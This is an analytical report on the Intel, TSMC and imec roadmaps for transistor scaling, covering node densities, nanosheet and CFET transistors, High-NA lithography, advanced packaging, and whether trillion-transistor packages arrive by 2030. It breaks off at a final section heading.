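# Intel, TSMC and imec roadmaps for continued transistor scaling

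## What the three organisations claim and what scaling means

Transistor scaling is the effort to build more transistors into each new generation of computer chips. A transistor is an electrical switch, and a modern processor contains billions of them. For half a century the industry has judged its progress by Moore's law. This is Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation, as revised in 1975, that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Intel, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Belgian research institute imec all publish roadmaps on which the growth continues into the 2030s, although many people now think the law has ended.

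A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A factory, or fab, builds many copies of the same circuit on the wafer and then cuts it into separate chips. Each chip goes into a package, the housing that connects it to the rest of the computer, and one package can hold several chips. Chris Auth, who leads the development of Intel's manufacturing processes, says in *What will computer chips look like in 2045?* (Patel, 2026) that a process has about 2,000 steps. Engineers tune each step until the fab can repeat the sequence on thousands of wafers a week.

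Each generation of this technology is called a node. Node names are not measurements, although they look like them. Intel's people say "14A" means 1.4 nanometres, but no part of the transistor is that size.

Intel designs and makes its own chips, and has recently tried to win orders to make chips for other companies too. TSMC only makes chips that its customers design. imec does research that chipmakers and equipment suppliers share, years before it reaches a fab. Most of its income comes from fees paid by these companies, which gives it an incentive to predict that scaling will continue for a long time. imec's roadmap is a sequence of transistor designs, while TSMC's is a sequence of nodes with a stated gain for each. Under its former chief executive Pat Gelsinger, Intel set a target of a trillion transistors in one package by 2030, which is easier to check than either roadmap.

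### What "Moore's law is alive" can mean

Moore's own version of his law is about the number of components per chip. *Moore looks beyond the law* (Physics Today, 2008) gives it as a prediction about density. People use the two interchangeably, though a chip can also gain transistors by getting bigger. The largest processors can barely grow any further, because a standard printing machine cannot produce a single chip much larger than 850 square millimetres. That leaves a choice between three quantities, which can move in different directions.

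- **Transistors per square millimetre** rise when engineers make the circuits smaller or stack them. This is scaling in the narrow sense.
- **Transistors per package** rise with density too, but also when a manufacturer simply puts more silicon into the package.
- **Transistors per dollar** depend on what a finished wafer costs and how many working chips come out of it.

If a company joins two identical chips in one package, the number of transistors per package doubles. Density stays the same, and each transistor costs slightly more because joining the chips adds expense. The chief executive could truthfully announce a doubling, even though computing would be no cheaper for customers.

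The third quantity is cost per transistor. Its decline made computers cheap, but its progress is now the weakest of the three. The engineer Mark Horowitz said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that density was still increasing but that "the cost per transistor has not been falling", and that some people thought it had risen slightly. He added that he did not run a fab and lacked exact numbers.

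### Gelsinger's defence, 2021 to 2024

Intel had conceded a slower pace years before Gelsinger took over. In July 2015 Brian Krzanich, then its chief executive, said the doubling was taking closer to two and a half years (Fortune, 2015).

Gelsinger, who returned to run Intel in 2021, took the opposite view. At a company event on 27 October 2021 (date from Benzinga's *Intel CEO Predicts Growth In Silicon Industry*, 2021), he predicted that Intel would "maintain or even go faster than Moore's law for the next decade" (quoted in 9to5Mac). He called this "Super Moore's Law". Lilly's *Intel CEO Vows To Keep Moore's Law Going* reports that he expected to "bend the curve faster than a doubling every two years".

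Shortly after the speech, the analyst Linley Gwennap asked Gelsinger whether "faster" referred to density, transistors per dollar, power and performance, or a particular cadence. According to the transcript in Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Pat Gelsinger on 'Super Moore's Law,' Making Multi-Billion Dollar Bets*, Gelsinger said he meant a doubling of transistors in a package of ordinary size. He said density would follow "a pretty good curve" for ten years, but by itself it "doesn't give you a doubling of the number of transistors" every two years, so packaging had to supply the rest. From the first day of the campaign, then, the law Gelsinger declared alive counted transistors per package, a detail few of the headlines mentioned.

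In August 2022, at Hot Chips, an annual conference for processor designers, Gelsinger spoke of "an aspiration" to go from 100 billion transistors in a package to "1 trillion by 2030", according to Intel's own announcement. Press accounts mostly dropped the word "aspiration", which is weaker than "plan". The starting figure already depended on combining many chips in one package. Electronic Design's *Plotting Out a Path to the Trillion Transistor Era* (2022) describes the product behind it, a graphics processor for the Aurora supercomputer that Intel assembled from nearly 50 pieces of active silicon, some of them made by TSMC. The pieces held just over 100 billion transistors and had a total area of 3,100 square millimetres, more than three and a half times that of the largest possible single chip. Stacking reduced the footprint to 2,330 square millimetres.

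A month later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared Moore's law dead. Gelsinger replied on 27 September 2022 that it was "alive and well", and that Intel would go through the periodic table for materials before giving up (TechPowerUp, *Moore's Law Alive and Well, We Will Exhaust the Periodic Table*, 2022). Both men had a commercial interest in their position. Gelsinger needed outside customers to commit to Intel nodes that did not yet exist. Nvidia's processors owe much of their improvement to design and software, so the company stands to benefit if smaller transistors no longer provide the gains.

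Intel's deadline for reaching a trillion transistors was already slightly imprecise. TechPowerUp reported it as "in a decade", and Intel (2022) repeated the target that December with 2030 in the headline and "the next decade" in the text.

Gelsinger later conceded at MIT that "we're no longer in the golden era of Moore's law" and that the industry was "probably doubling, effectively, closer to every three years now". Brown's *Intel CEO*, an article from MIT's business school, quotes these remarks and reports that he also admitted the law's economics had shifted.

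Gelsinger gave the talk in March 2023, but much of the press reported his remarks as news that December, and they still circulate with the later date. Brown places the talk shortly before Gordon Moore's death in late March, and MIT News' *A glimpse inside Intel* covered it at the time as an event of the previous Friday. Sims explains in *Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger says Moore's Law isn't dead* that the confusion arose because MIT posted the video only months later. The date matters somewhat because it shows that Gelsinger made the concession in the middle of his campaign, not at the end. In the same talk, he repeated the trillion target and told the MIT audience that there was still "about a decade in front of us".

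At the Computex trade show in 2024, he said, "Unlike what Jensen might have you believe, Moore's Law is alive and well," and again promised a trillion transistors in a package by the end of the decade, according to Digital Trends' *Intel goes to war with Nvidia and Qualcomm*.

### The arithmetic of a trillion

Going from 100 billion in 2022 to a trillion in 2030 is a tenfold increase, or about 3.32 doublings, which works out to one doubling every 2.4 years. The table shows what other rates would give from the same starting point.

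| Time to double | Growth over eight years | Transistors in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years (Moore's law) | 16 times | 1.6 trillion |
| 2.4 years (the Intel target) | 10 times | 1 trillion |
| 2.5 years (Krzanich, 2015) | 9.2 times | 920 billion |
| 3 years (Gelsinger at MIT) | 6.3 times | 630 billion |

Intel's target is slower than Moore's law. If Intel meets it exactly on time, it will have delivered a little over 60% of the transistors that doubling every two years would have given, even when counted per package, the most generous measure available. That is hard to reconcile with the 2021 promise to go faster than Moore's law for a decade. The pace is almost the same as the one Krzanich described as a slowdown in 2015.

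The three-year row depends on what Gelsinger thought was doubling. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence* interprets him as meaning only manufacturing processes, and therefore density, but notes that he did not say so explicitly. This reading fits his 2021 answer to Gwennap and makes the MIT talk internally consistent. Density then supplies a factor of 6.3, and more silicon must supply the remaining factor of about 1.6. A package like the Aurora processor would have to grow from 3,100 square millimetres of silicon to roughly 4,900. If he instead meant that whole packages were doubling only every three years, the industry would have had to speed up considerably for Intel to reach its target.

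The loose deadline also matters. Growing tenfold in ten years means doubling every three years, the pace Gelsinger conceded at MIT, so reaching a trillion transistors by 2032 would need no acceleration on either reading.

In 2023, Brown still puts the most advanced products at about 100 billion transistors, with seven years left to reach a trillion instead of eight. Tenfold growth in that time needs a doubling every 2.1 years, which is close to the two years Brown gives. Brown describes this as a doubling of density, but strictly the transistor count per package has to double.

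### After Gelsinger

Gelsinger left Intel in December 2024; Yildirim (2026), in *AI Hype Delivers Intel Its Fastest Revenue Growth in 15 Years*, writes that the company more or less ousted him. In March 2025 he joined Playground Global, a venture capital firm, and became executive chairman of xLight, a company it funds. xLight is developing a laser to replace the light source in extreme-ultraviolet printing machines, which draw the finest patterns on advanced chips. He said in Fidelity's *Ex-Intel CEO Gelsinger joins venture capital firm Playground Global* that the laser would let the industry "keep advancing the capacity of Moore's Law into the future".

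Gelsinger has since changed his assessment. In More Than Moore's *An Interview with Pat Gelsinger (2026)*, he denied that the law was dead but said that "we've put it on an economic pause, because transistors haven't gotten cheaper". He said the industry could still build more transistors, but not at a lower cost. In July 2026, he described his work to WIRED as "waking Moore's law from its nap" by using better light.

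This is the per-dollar reading of Moore's law, and under it the former Intel chief executive, who spent three years insisting that the law was alive, now agrees with much of what the sceptics say. He has not strictly contradicted himself, because at Intel he was counting transistors per package. His incentives have also changed. At Intel he had fabs to fill and wanted the law to be seen as healthy, but he now chairs a company promoting a laser as a remedy, so he benefits if people believe the law is faltering but fixable. That is no reason to dismiss his new view, which matches what Horowitz said without a laser to promote.

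Lip-Bu Tan, who took over Intel in March 2025, talks about scaling mainly as something that has to be profitable. In July 2025 he told investors that Intel would build capacity for 14A, the node after its current 18A, only if it had a significant outside customer: "I will only invest when I'm confident those returns exist." Oreskovic (2025) pointed out in *Did Intel's CEO just signal that the chipmaker could abandon Moore's Law?* that without 14A Intel would cease to be a leading-edge manufacturer, and that some observers took Tan's statement as a veiled request for government money. The American government took a 10% stake in Intel that August.

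By June 2026 the threat had receded. Tan told the podcast hosts Sarah Guo and Elad Gil, in *Re-engineering the Semiconductor Supply Chain with Intel CEO Lip Bu Tan* (2026), that 14A was on its way to production and that Intel was planning two further nodes. He said the path existed but was "going to be more and more expensive and more difficult to do". On Moore's law, he said that a chipmaker can still double performance but "cannot double down on the cost and area". When Guo asked how long miniaturisation could continue, he talked about nodes, packaging and new materials such as glass and artificial diamond, but gave no transistor count. The tenfold goal he named in the interview was for shareholders' returns over five to ten years.

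Tan needs foundry customers as badly as Gelsinger did, and he courts them with talk of yield (the share of chips that work) and trust rather than transistor counts. Peddie (2026) reports in *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* that he wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new kind of processor, possibly modelled on the brain, and that his benchmark is the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts.

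TSMC's node figures imply slower density growth than any of these speeches do. According to SemiAnalysis, N2, TSMC's first node with nanosheet transistors (whose gates surround thin stacked sheets of silicon), increases density by a factor of a little over 1.15. TSMC has no motive to understate this figure, because it makes its money by persuading customers to move to each new node. At 1.15 times per node, doubling the density takes five nodes. One node is too few to establish a trend, and later ones may do better. But if TSMC released four such nodes in eight years, density would rise by a factor of only 1.75, and a package would need nearly six times as much silicon to hold ten times as many transistors.

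## Fitting more transistors onto each chip

Chip designers build logic from rows of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple operation. The area the logic takes up depends largely on cell height (the depth of a row) and gate pitch (the distance between neighbouring transistor gates along the row). Some cells are several gate pitches wide, but the product of the two lengths is still a good proxy for area. If that product halves, roughly twice as many transistors fit into the same space.

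Engineers measure cell height in tracks, the parallel lanes for the metal wires that cross a cell. On imec's current roadmap, a cell of the 2-nanometre generation has six tracks of 22 nanometres each, so it is 132 nanometres tall. Engineers can shorten the cell by making the wires finer or using fewer of them.

Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives the dimensions below. The last two columns are calculations from imec's figures.

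| Node | Expected | Tracks | Gate pitch × cell height (nm) | Area (nm²) | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2025 | 6 | 48 × 132 | 6,336 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 5.5 | 45 × 115 | 5,175 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 5.5 | 42 × 98 | 4,116 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 4.5 | 42 × 80 | 3,360 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 4 | 42 × 64 | 2,688 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 3 | 39 × 50 | 1,950 | 3.2 |

Cell area shrinks by a factor of about 3.2 over 13 years, so density doubles every seven to eight years. Over the same period, density would rise 90-fold under Moore's law and 20-fold at the three-year doubling that Gelsinger conceded at MIT. About four-fifths of the 3.2-fold gain (on a logarithmic scale) comes from shorter cells, because the gate pitch hardly changes after 2030.

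imec expects density to double about every nine years up to A10 and about every seven years after that. The faster scaling would begin just when the industry has to switch to a kind of transistor that nobody yet makes commercially.

### Nanosheets and backside power delivery

In the previous design, the FinFET, the channel that carries the current is an upright fin with the gate on three sides. Chipmakers saved space by using fewer fins per transistor, but each fin they removed reduced the current the transistor could carry. Stacked nanosheets can carry more current in the same area, and they leak less when the transistor is off because the gate surrounds them on all four sides.

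The sheets are hard to make because they may be only five nanometres thick, about 15 atoms, and the fab must remove the material between them and fill the gaps with gate metal. But chipmakers have brought them into production. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026) lists Intel's 18A with four sheets and TSMC's N2 with three, and notes that Samsung sold a nanosheet chip for cryptocurrency mining in 2022.

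imec's *Logic CMOS scaling* predicts that nanosheets will bring cells down from six tracks to five. The 2026 roadmap is less ambitious and stops at 5.5 before the next type of transistor arrives. To get as far as A10, imec wants to add the forksheet, an insulating wall that lets neighbouring transistors stand closer together.

Backside power delivery moves the power lines to the back of the chip, leaving more room for signal wires on the front. In an ordinary chip, power enters from the front and may cross 15 or more layers of metal before it reaches a transistor, and some is lost on the way. To make the new design, the fab bonds the finished front of the wafer to a support, thins the silicon and makes contacts through the back. Intel already does this in 18A. Its PowerVia connects to the transistor's contacts, while TSMC's Super Power Rail connects directly to the source and drain, the two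 ends of the channel. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) describes TSMC's method as harder to make but better for scaling.

TSMC will introduce backside power delivery with A16. In the VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026), the programme summary of a leading device conference, TSMC reports an 8 to 10% gain in chip density over N2P, an improved N2, with mass production in the fourth quarter of 2026. The gain is useful but can be made only once. Many chips don't need backside power, and both TSMC and imec expect front-side power to remain an option for nanosheet nodes.

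### High-NA EUV and TSMC's decision to wait

Chipmakers need higher-resolution printing to make finer wires. Today's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines can print lines about 13 nanometres wide, so the tightest parallel wires they can print in one exposure repeat every 26 nanometres. High-NA EUV machines, which have larger mirrors, can print 8-nanometre lines that repeat every 16 nanometres. However, their optics shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold, so each exposure covers half the usual area.

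Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* reports that imec expects wires to repeat every 20 to 22 nanometres at A14. A chipmaker can print these with one High-NA exposure or with several exposures on a standard machine. Using several exposures takes more steps and leaves more room for error, but it works, so the choice between the two at this node depends mainly on cost. More Than Moore reaches the same conclusion about IBM, which built its latest stacked transistors without a High-NA machine and expects to use one later.

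Intel and imec place High-NA at the 14-angstrom generation, while TSMC does not plan to use it for A14. TSMC's two other nodes for 2029 are variants of A14, so they offer no obvious point to switch either. The most likely explanation is that TSMC expects extra exposures on familiar machines to cost less than expensive new machines. Intel has already invested in High-NA, and in December 2025 it accepted the industry's first commercial High-NA machine. imec isn't a neutral judge of the technology, since it runs a High-NA laboratory jointly with ASML, which makes the machines.

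The disagreement may not last. On imec's roadmap, wires shrink until they repeat every 12 to 16 nanometres by A3, at or beyond the limit of a single High-NA exposure. imec suggests that chipmakers might by then need another generation of machines, called hyper-NA.

### CFET: stacking the two types of transistor

Logic needs two types of transistor, n-type and p-type. In every chip on sale, they sit side by side with a gap between them. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) stacks one on top of the other, so the gap no longer adds to the cell's height.

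On imec's own dimensions, the A7 cell, the first meant for CFET, is only 18% smaller than the A10 cell before it, although diagrams of CFET suggest that density will double. Wires and contacts still need space. Other published figures are larger, but they make different comparisons. Intel has spoken of a 30 to 50% shrink in logic circuitry from its CFET experiments, and Mujtaba gives a density gain of 1.6 to 1.8 times over nanosheets without naming a node. IBM's halving of cell area is relative to its own 2-nanometre process, several generations earlier.

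Chipmakers can build a CFET in two main ways. In the monolithic version, the fab makes both transistors in one sequence on one wafer. In the sequential version, it bonds a second layer of silicon on top and builds the upper transistors there, or bonds two wafers that already carry transistors. Whenever the fab makes the upper transistor second, the high temperatures normally needed can ruin the one underneath. IBM found that conventional processing raised a transistor's switch-on voltage from 0.35 to 0.55 volts and increased gate leakage a hundredfold. IBM says it has solved this by making the gates differently.

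Narrower cells also make it harder to maintain speed, because their sheets are narrower and carry less current. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* (2026) describes simulations of a ring oscillator, a loop of simple circuits that engineers use to measure speed, at A7, A5 and A3. At A7, researchers had to reduce unwanted capacitance around the gate just to match the speed of N2. A5 also needed the forksheet wall, and A3 needed silicon with a different crystal orientation for each type of transistor. These results suggest that CFETs increase density, but that engineers will have to work hard to avoid losing speed.

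Laboratory CFETs have improved quickly. At the June 2026 VLSI Symposium, Intel showed working CFET inverters, the simplest logic circuit, with a gate pitch of 45 nanometres. They had two sheets in each transistor, power from the back and, unusually, the p-type transistor on top. Samsung reached 42 nanometres, the gate pitch imec specifies for A7, with three sheets in each transistor. Six months earlier, TSMC had a CFET ring oscillator with 101 stages, according to EMSNow's *The 2025 IEEE International Electron Devices Meeting To Showcase Latest Technologies* (2025).

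Gate pitch is the easier half of the problem, though, since nearly all the area savings imec expects after A10 come from reducing cell height. A ring of 101 inverters has about 200 transistors, while a commercial processor needs billions of working transistors. TSMC has not announced a date for CFET. *Dr. Y.J. Mii on TSMC Technology Leadership in 2026* (Nenni, 2026) reports that TSMC's co-chief operating officer presented CFET as research, unlike A14 and its variants.

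IBM's announcements show how far a laboratory density can be from a product. In 2021 it announced a 2-nanometre technology with the equivalent of 333 million transistors per square millimetre. More Than Moore recalculates this from the cell dimensions as 219 to 273 million, and puts TSMC's N2, the densest process on its list that is now in production, at 236 million. IBM's 2026 announcement of a CFET implies 666 million. The same recalculation gives 382 to 548 million, and IBM expects to need at least five years to bring the CFET to market.

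### Channels a few atoms thick

imec expects silicon to become the obstacle after A3. Once the channel is shorter than 10 nanometres, current leaks through it even when the transistor is off, unless the channel is also extremely thin. Silicon that thin conducts badly, but imec explained in January 2025 that some other crystals, such as molybdenum disulphide, form layers about 0.7 nanometres thick and should still conduct well. imec wants to use them in CFETs at A2.

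Almost every manufacturing step has to change for this. The best layers grow at about 1,000°C on materials such as sapphire, and the fab then has to peel them off and transfer them to the chip without tearing them. Their surfaces form few chemical bonds, so the insulating layer under the gate doesn't stick easily. Firing ions into the material, the usual way of adding impurities to silicon, damages a layer this thin. No one has found a single material that is good for both types of transistor.

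At the 2026 VLSI Symposium, imec reported making both types of transistor on one wafer, using molybdenum disulphide for the n-type and tungsten diselenide for the p-type. It made them with EUV printing and the equipment of a full-size fab. The closest contacts were 50 nanometres apart, slightly looser than the gate pitch of today's N2. The transistors used single flat layers rather than stacks. imec plans to try the materials first in less demanding parts of a chip, such as power switches, from A7 onwards.

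### How imec's dates have moved

In February 2023, imec expected to reach the A2 node by 2036, with a new node every two to two and a half years. PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap* covered a version that put A2 in 2039. The May 2026 roadmap puts it around 2041, and the one Mujtaba describes puts it in 2043. A2 was 13 years away in February 2023 and about 15 years away in May 2026. The interval between nodes has lengthened to two and a half to three years.

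The two roadmaps from 2026 also disagree about A7, which Tom's Hardware dates to 2033 and Mujtaba to 2034. Mujtaba says his years mark the end of development, not the start of production, but that can't explain why his dates are later, because development ends before production begins. imec's own article on CFETs ties them to A7 without giving a year. The one-year difference is small compared with A2's delay of five to seven years.

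The timeline for High-NA EUV lithography has also slipped. eeNews Europe's *imec charts path beyond 1nm* forecast a commercial roll-out in 2024, imec (2023) forecast volume manufacturing in 2025 or 2026, and the current roadmap implies 2028.

Imec has relaxed its planned dimensions as well as its dates. Undated imec slides by Samavedam, in *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, give a gate pitch of 40 to 44 nanometres for A14 and 36 to 40 for A7. The 2026 figures are 45 nanometres for A14 and 42 for A7. The A7 node will therefore arrive later than imec once expected and fit fewer transistors into the same area.

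### What TSMC and Intel promise

TSMC's plans only reach 2029, but customers can hold the company to them. TSMC intends to present details of its A14 process at a conference on 12 December 2026. According to 凤凰网's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026), a Chinese preview of the conference paper, A14 increases chip density by about 20% over N2, and production is due in 2028. The density increase is close to the 22% that imec's cell dimensions imply. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, reports that TSMC has released a nearly final design kit, so customers can start work on real products.

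The steps around A14 are smaller. TSMC (2026) lists N2U for 2028, which is 2 to 3% denser than N2P, and A13 for 2029, which takes 6% less area than A14. A12, also for 2029, adds backside power to A14. If the gains from A14 and A13 multiply, density rises by about 28% between 2025 and 2029, a rate at which it would take 11 years to double. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *IEDM 2025 Round-Up*, write that improvements in scaling, power and cost "have slowed to a crawl", though they also see promising ideas for the next decade.

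Intel is behind TSMC on transistor density. The denser version of Intel's 18A has a gate pitch of 50 nanometres and a cell height of 160 nanometres, which makes its cell about 26% larger than imec's N2 cell. More Than Moore lists 184 million transistors per square millimetre for 18A and 236 million for TSMC's N2, even though 18A has backside power and N2 does not. The follow-up, 18A-P, improves performance by about 9% at the same power but stays compatible with 18A designs, so it does little to close the density gap.

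### Memory shrinks more slowly than logic

All these figures overstate what a real chip achieves, because much of its area is SRAM, the fast memory that holds data close to the logic. A standard SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Manufacturers had already packed it about as tightly as they could, and the techniques that shorten a logic cell do little to shrink it.

Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026) reports that TSMC's SRAM cell has barely shrunk since the N5 node of 2020 and that A14 would reduce it by nearly 20%. 凤凰网 gives the new size as under 0.017 square micrometres, which implies that the old cell measured about 0.021. More Than Moore lists N2's cell at 0.0175, which would make A14's barely smaller. That number looks too low, because the same list gives N2 and Intel's 18A the same SRAM density, 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, and 18A's cell measures 0.021.

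If the 20% figure is right, memory density rises by a quarter between 2020 and 2028, while logic density roughly doubles. A design that was half logic and half memory on N5 would take up about 64% of its original area on A14. CFET could help because it also stacks the memory cell's transistors. IBM's research points to a cell of 0.011 square micrometres, but such a cell is at least five years from the market.

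### Transistor counts so far

Published densities give a rough check on imec's pace. More Than Moore lists TSMC's density as 108 million transistors per square millimetre at N7 and 236 million at N2. Mujtaba dates these nodes to 2018 and 2025, so density has been doubling about every six years. imec's seven to eight years per doubling would be a modest further slowdown, which makes its dimensions believable even if its dates keep slipping.

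These densities are calculated from cell dimensions, and the density of a finished processor can differ. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) published the first results from a database of actual processors, which his firm has built with colleagues at MIT. His graph compares the average number of transistors per CPU each year from 1975 to 2025 with a line that doubles every two years. Koomey concludes that "Moore's law is definitely slowing". The graph counts transistors per chip, so growth has slowed even though larger chips raise the count.

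## Putting more silicon into one package

On imec's schedule, denser circuits alone would take about 25 years to raise a chip's transistor count tenfold. Chip size is also limited, because the reticle, the template that carries the circuit pattern, can print a field no larger than 26 by 33 millimetres (858 square millimetres). Nvidia's largest chips already fill that field. To use more transistors than fit in that area, designers have to split the processor across several chips and join them in one package.

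Splitting a processor into smaller chips also wastes much less silicon, because a large chip is more likely to contain a defect and a defect ruins the whole chip. Electronic Design reports that Gelsinger also pointed out that each piece can use whichever node suits it, so only the parts that benefit need the expensive new node. However, signals then have to travel between chips, and advanced packaging is largely an attempt to shorten that distance and reduce the energy needed.

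### Side by side: CoWoS and EMIB

In TSMC's CoWoS, the compute chips and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit on an interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring that carries signals between them. The interposer sits on the substrate, the base of the package. An interposer can be larger than one reticle, but the fab then has to print it in several fields whose wires line up exactly at the seams. One version, CoWoS-L, uses small silicon bridges inside the interposer instead of one large piece of silicon.

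In EMIB, Intel embeds bridges in the substrate, beneath the edges where two chips meet, instead of using an interposer. Intel's *Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) revolutionizes chip packaging interconnect technology* (2025) explains that the chips need closely spaced connections only above the bridge and can use coarser ones elsewhere. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical wires through the bridges to help supply power to the memory.

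Gardner, in *Intel Foundry's Advanced Packaging Innovations Lead the Industry*, argues that small bridges are cheaper than large interposers. Few large rectangles fit on a round wafer, so interposers for packages above eight reticles may use as little as 60% of the wafer, while small bridges use about 90%. The geometry is sound, although Gardner runs Intel's packaging business and has a product to sell.

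Material is only part of the cost, though. *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026) gives a yield above 98% for TSMC's current largest CoWoS package and a reported figure of about 90% for Intel's EMIB-T. When a package fails at this stage, the expensive working chips in it can be lost too. If the reported figure is right, Intel could easily lose more on those chips than it saves on interposers.

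### Stacking: SoIC and Foveros

Stacking puts one chip on top of another. TSMC's SoIC and Intel's Foveros Direct both use hybrid bonding, in which copper pads on the two chips join directly, without solder. (Intel also uses the Foveros name for packages in which chips sit side by side on an interposer.)

The pads can be much closer together than solder bumps. First-generation EMIB spaced its connections 55 micrometres apart, according to Intel (2024), or about 330 per square millimetre on a square grid. In 2026 Intel engineers demonstrated EMIB-T at 25 micrometres, or 1,600 per square millimetre. SoIC reached 6 micrometres in 2025, or about 28,000 per square millimetre, and TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) gives 4.5 micrometres for 2029, or about 49,000. In 2022 Intel reported a laboratory spacing of 3 micrometres, which makes the connections about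 as dense as those inside a single chip.

Stacking chips is the only way to put more transistors above each square millimetre of the package, but it also traps heat. The lower chip may overheat because it is buried, and the upper one has to draw its power through or around the chip below. Many designers put memory at the bottom because it produces less heat than compute circuits.

AMD's MI455X, an AI processor announced in 2026, combines both kinds of joining. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* describes two base chips that hold cache memory and data links, each with four compute chips bonded on top. CoWoS-L connects the base chips to each other, to two input-output chips and to 12 stacks of HBM. The compute chips use TSMC's N2, and the rest use an older node.

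### Bad chips and bent packages

The more pieces a package has, the more likely it is that one of them is faulty. If a package holds 30 pieces and each has a 99% chance of working, all 30 will work only 74% of the time. At 99.9% each, the figure is 97%. Manufacturers therefore test chips individually before assembly, and Intel sells this testing as a service.

Large packages also bend, because silicon and the materials around it expand by different amounts when they heat up. Chips can't connect reliably to a surface that isn't flat. Intel has exhibited a test package measuring 240 by 240 millimetres, roughly the area of 67 reticles, and SemiAnalysis saw severe warping in the sample.

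### The packaging roadmaps

TSMC gives its planned package sizes in multiples of the 858-square-millimetre reticle limit. These sizes cover the whole interposer, including the space for memory, so a 14-reticle package holds only about ten large compute chips. The table combines TSMC's April 2026 announcement with details from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* and TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*.

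| Year | Size in reticles | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.5 | Up to 12 HBM stacks |
| 2027 | 9.5 | 12 HBM stacks |
| 2028 | 14 | About 10 large compute chips, 20 HBM stacks |
| 2029 | More than 14 | Up to 24 HBM stacks |
| 2029 | 40 (SoW-X) | Up to 64 HBM stacks |

TSMC's SoW-X is a wafer-sized system equivalent to 16 CoWoS packages. The company also plans to be able to stack one A14 chip on another in 2029.

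Intel plans packages of more than eight reticles in 2026 and more than 12 by 2028. In December 2025 it showed a 12-reticle concept with 16 compute elements and 24 HBM stacks. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB-T heads for fab rollout this year* noted that this was larger than the 9.5-reticle maximum in TSMC's plans at the time. Four months later, TSMC extended its plans to 14 reticles.

TSMC projects that the number of compute transistors in its largest packages will grow 48-fold between 2024 and 2029. Most of that growth would come from adding silicon. Using 24 chips instead of two accounts for a factor of 12, and higher density accounts for the other factor of four.

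The 48-fold figure is generous. It starts from two chips on N7, a node from 2018, although Nvidia was already using a newer node in 2024. The cell densities in the previous section give a gain of about 2.6-fold from N7 to A14, not fourfold. The 24 chips are also arranged in 12 stacks of two, so if the lower chips hold cache, only 12 are left for compute. Correcting for the density gain and the number of compute chips reduces the growth to about 16-fold, which is still a doubling every 15 months and far faster than Moore's law.

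### Is the trillion on course?

TSMC has made the same forecast as Intel. At the IEDM conference in December 2023, it predicted packages with more than a trillion transistors and single chips with 200 billion around 2030, according to Shilov in *TSMC charts a course to trillion-transistor chips*. Three months later, TSMC's chairman and chief scientist were less definite about the date, expecting a trillion-transistor graphics processor "within a decade" (Liu and Wong, 2024, *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU*).

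The next table compares actual products against steady tenfold growth from Intel's Ponte Vecchio, the Aurora processor Gelsinger started his count with. The table excludes HBM.

| Package | Year | Transistors (billions) | Needed for a trillion in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Ponte Vecchio | 2022 | 100 | 100 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2024 | 208 | 178 |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 320 | 316 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 336 | 316 |

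Halfway to the deadline, the industry is almost exactly on schedule, but neither of the packages that put it there is Intel's. Intel's web page *Semiconductor Chip Packaging* still advertised the 2030 goal in November 2026, and still presented Ponte Vecchio as the most complex chip of its kind that Intel had mass-produced. To reach a trillion transistors in time with a processor of its own, Intel would have to double Ponte Vecchio's count about every 14 months, and it is more likely to reach a trillion by packaging chips for another company.

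A package can reach a trillion transistors by holding more chips, without denser transistors. TweakTown's *TSMC executives outline how they'll get to a monster 1 trillion transistor* gives 104 billion for each of Blackwell's two chips, so ten of them would hold 1.04 trillion. Rubin also has two compute chips at the reticle limit. NVIDIA's total works out to about 168 billion for each, so six would be enough and ten would hold 1.7 trillion. If TSMC delivers its 14-reticle package in 2028 and a customer fills it with chips like these, the industry will pass the target two years early.

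Customers may not want to put that much silicon into one package. In March 2026 Nvidia presented Rubin Ultra, a processor for 2027 with four large compute chips. At Rubin's density, it would hold about 670 billion transistors. Within weeks, TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) cited a Taiwanese newspaper's report that Nvidia would stay with two chips. Four would have needed a package of 7.5 to 8 reticles, which would have greatly reduced yield and raised costs. In June, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* cited a similar account from SemiAnalysis, which attributed the change to "manufacturing execution concerns".

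The reports are unofficial, but if they are right, they are evidence against the roadmaps, because eight reticles is well within the 9.5 that TSMC offers for 2027. TSMC's biggest customers may decline to buy a package size that it can make. Nvidia can sell the same number of compute chips in twice as many packages and connect them on a circuit board. With two chips at Rubin's density, Rubin Ultra would stay near 336 billion transistors in 2027, below the roughly 420 billion scheduled for that year, and Nvidia would then have three years to triple its count.

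### What to count

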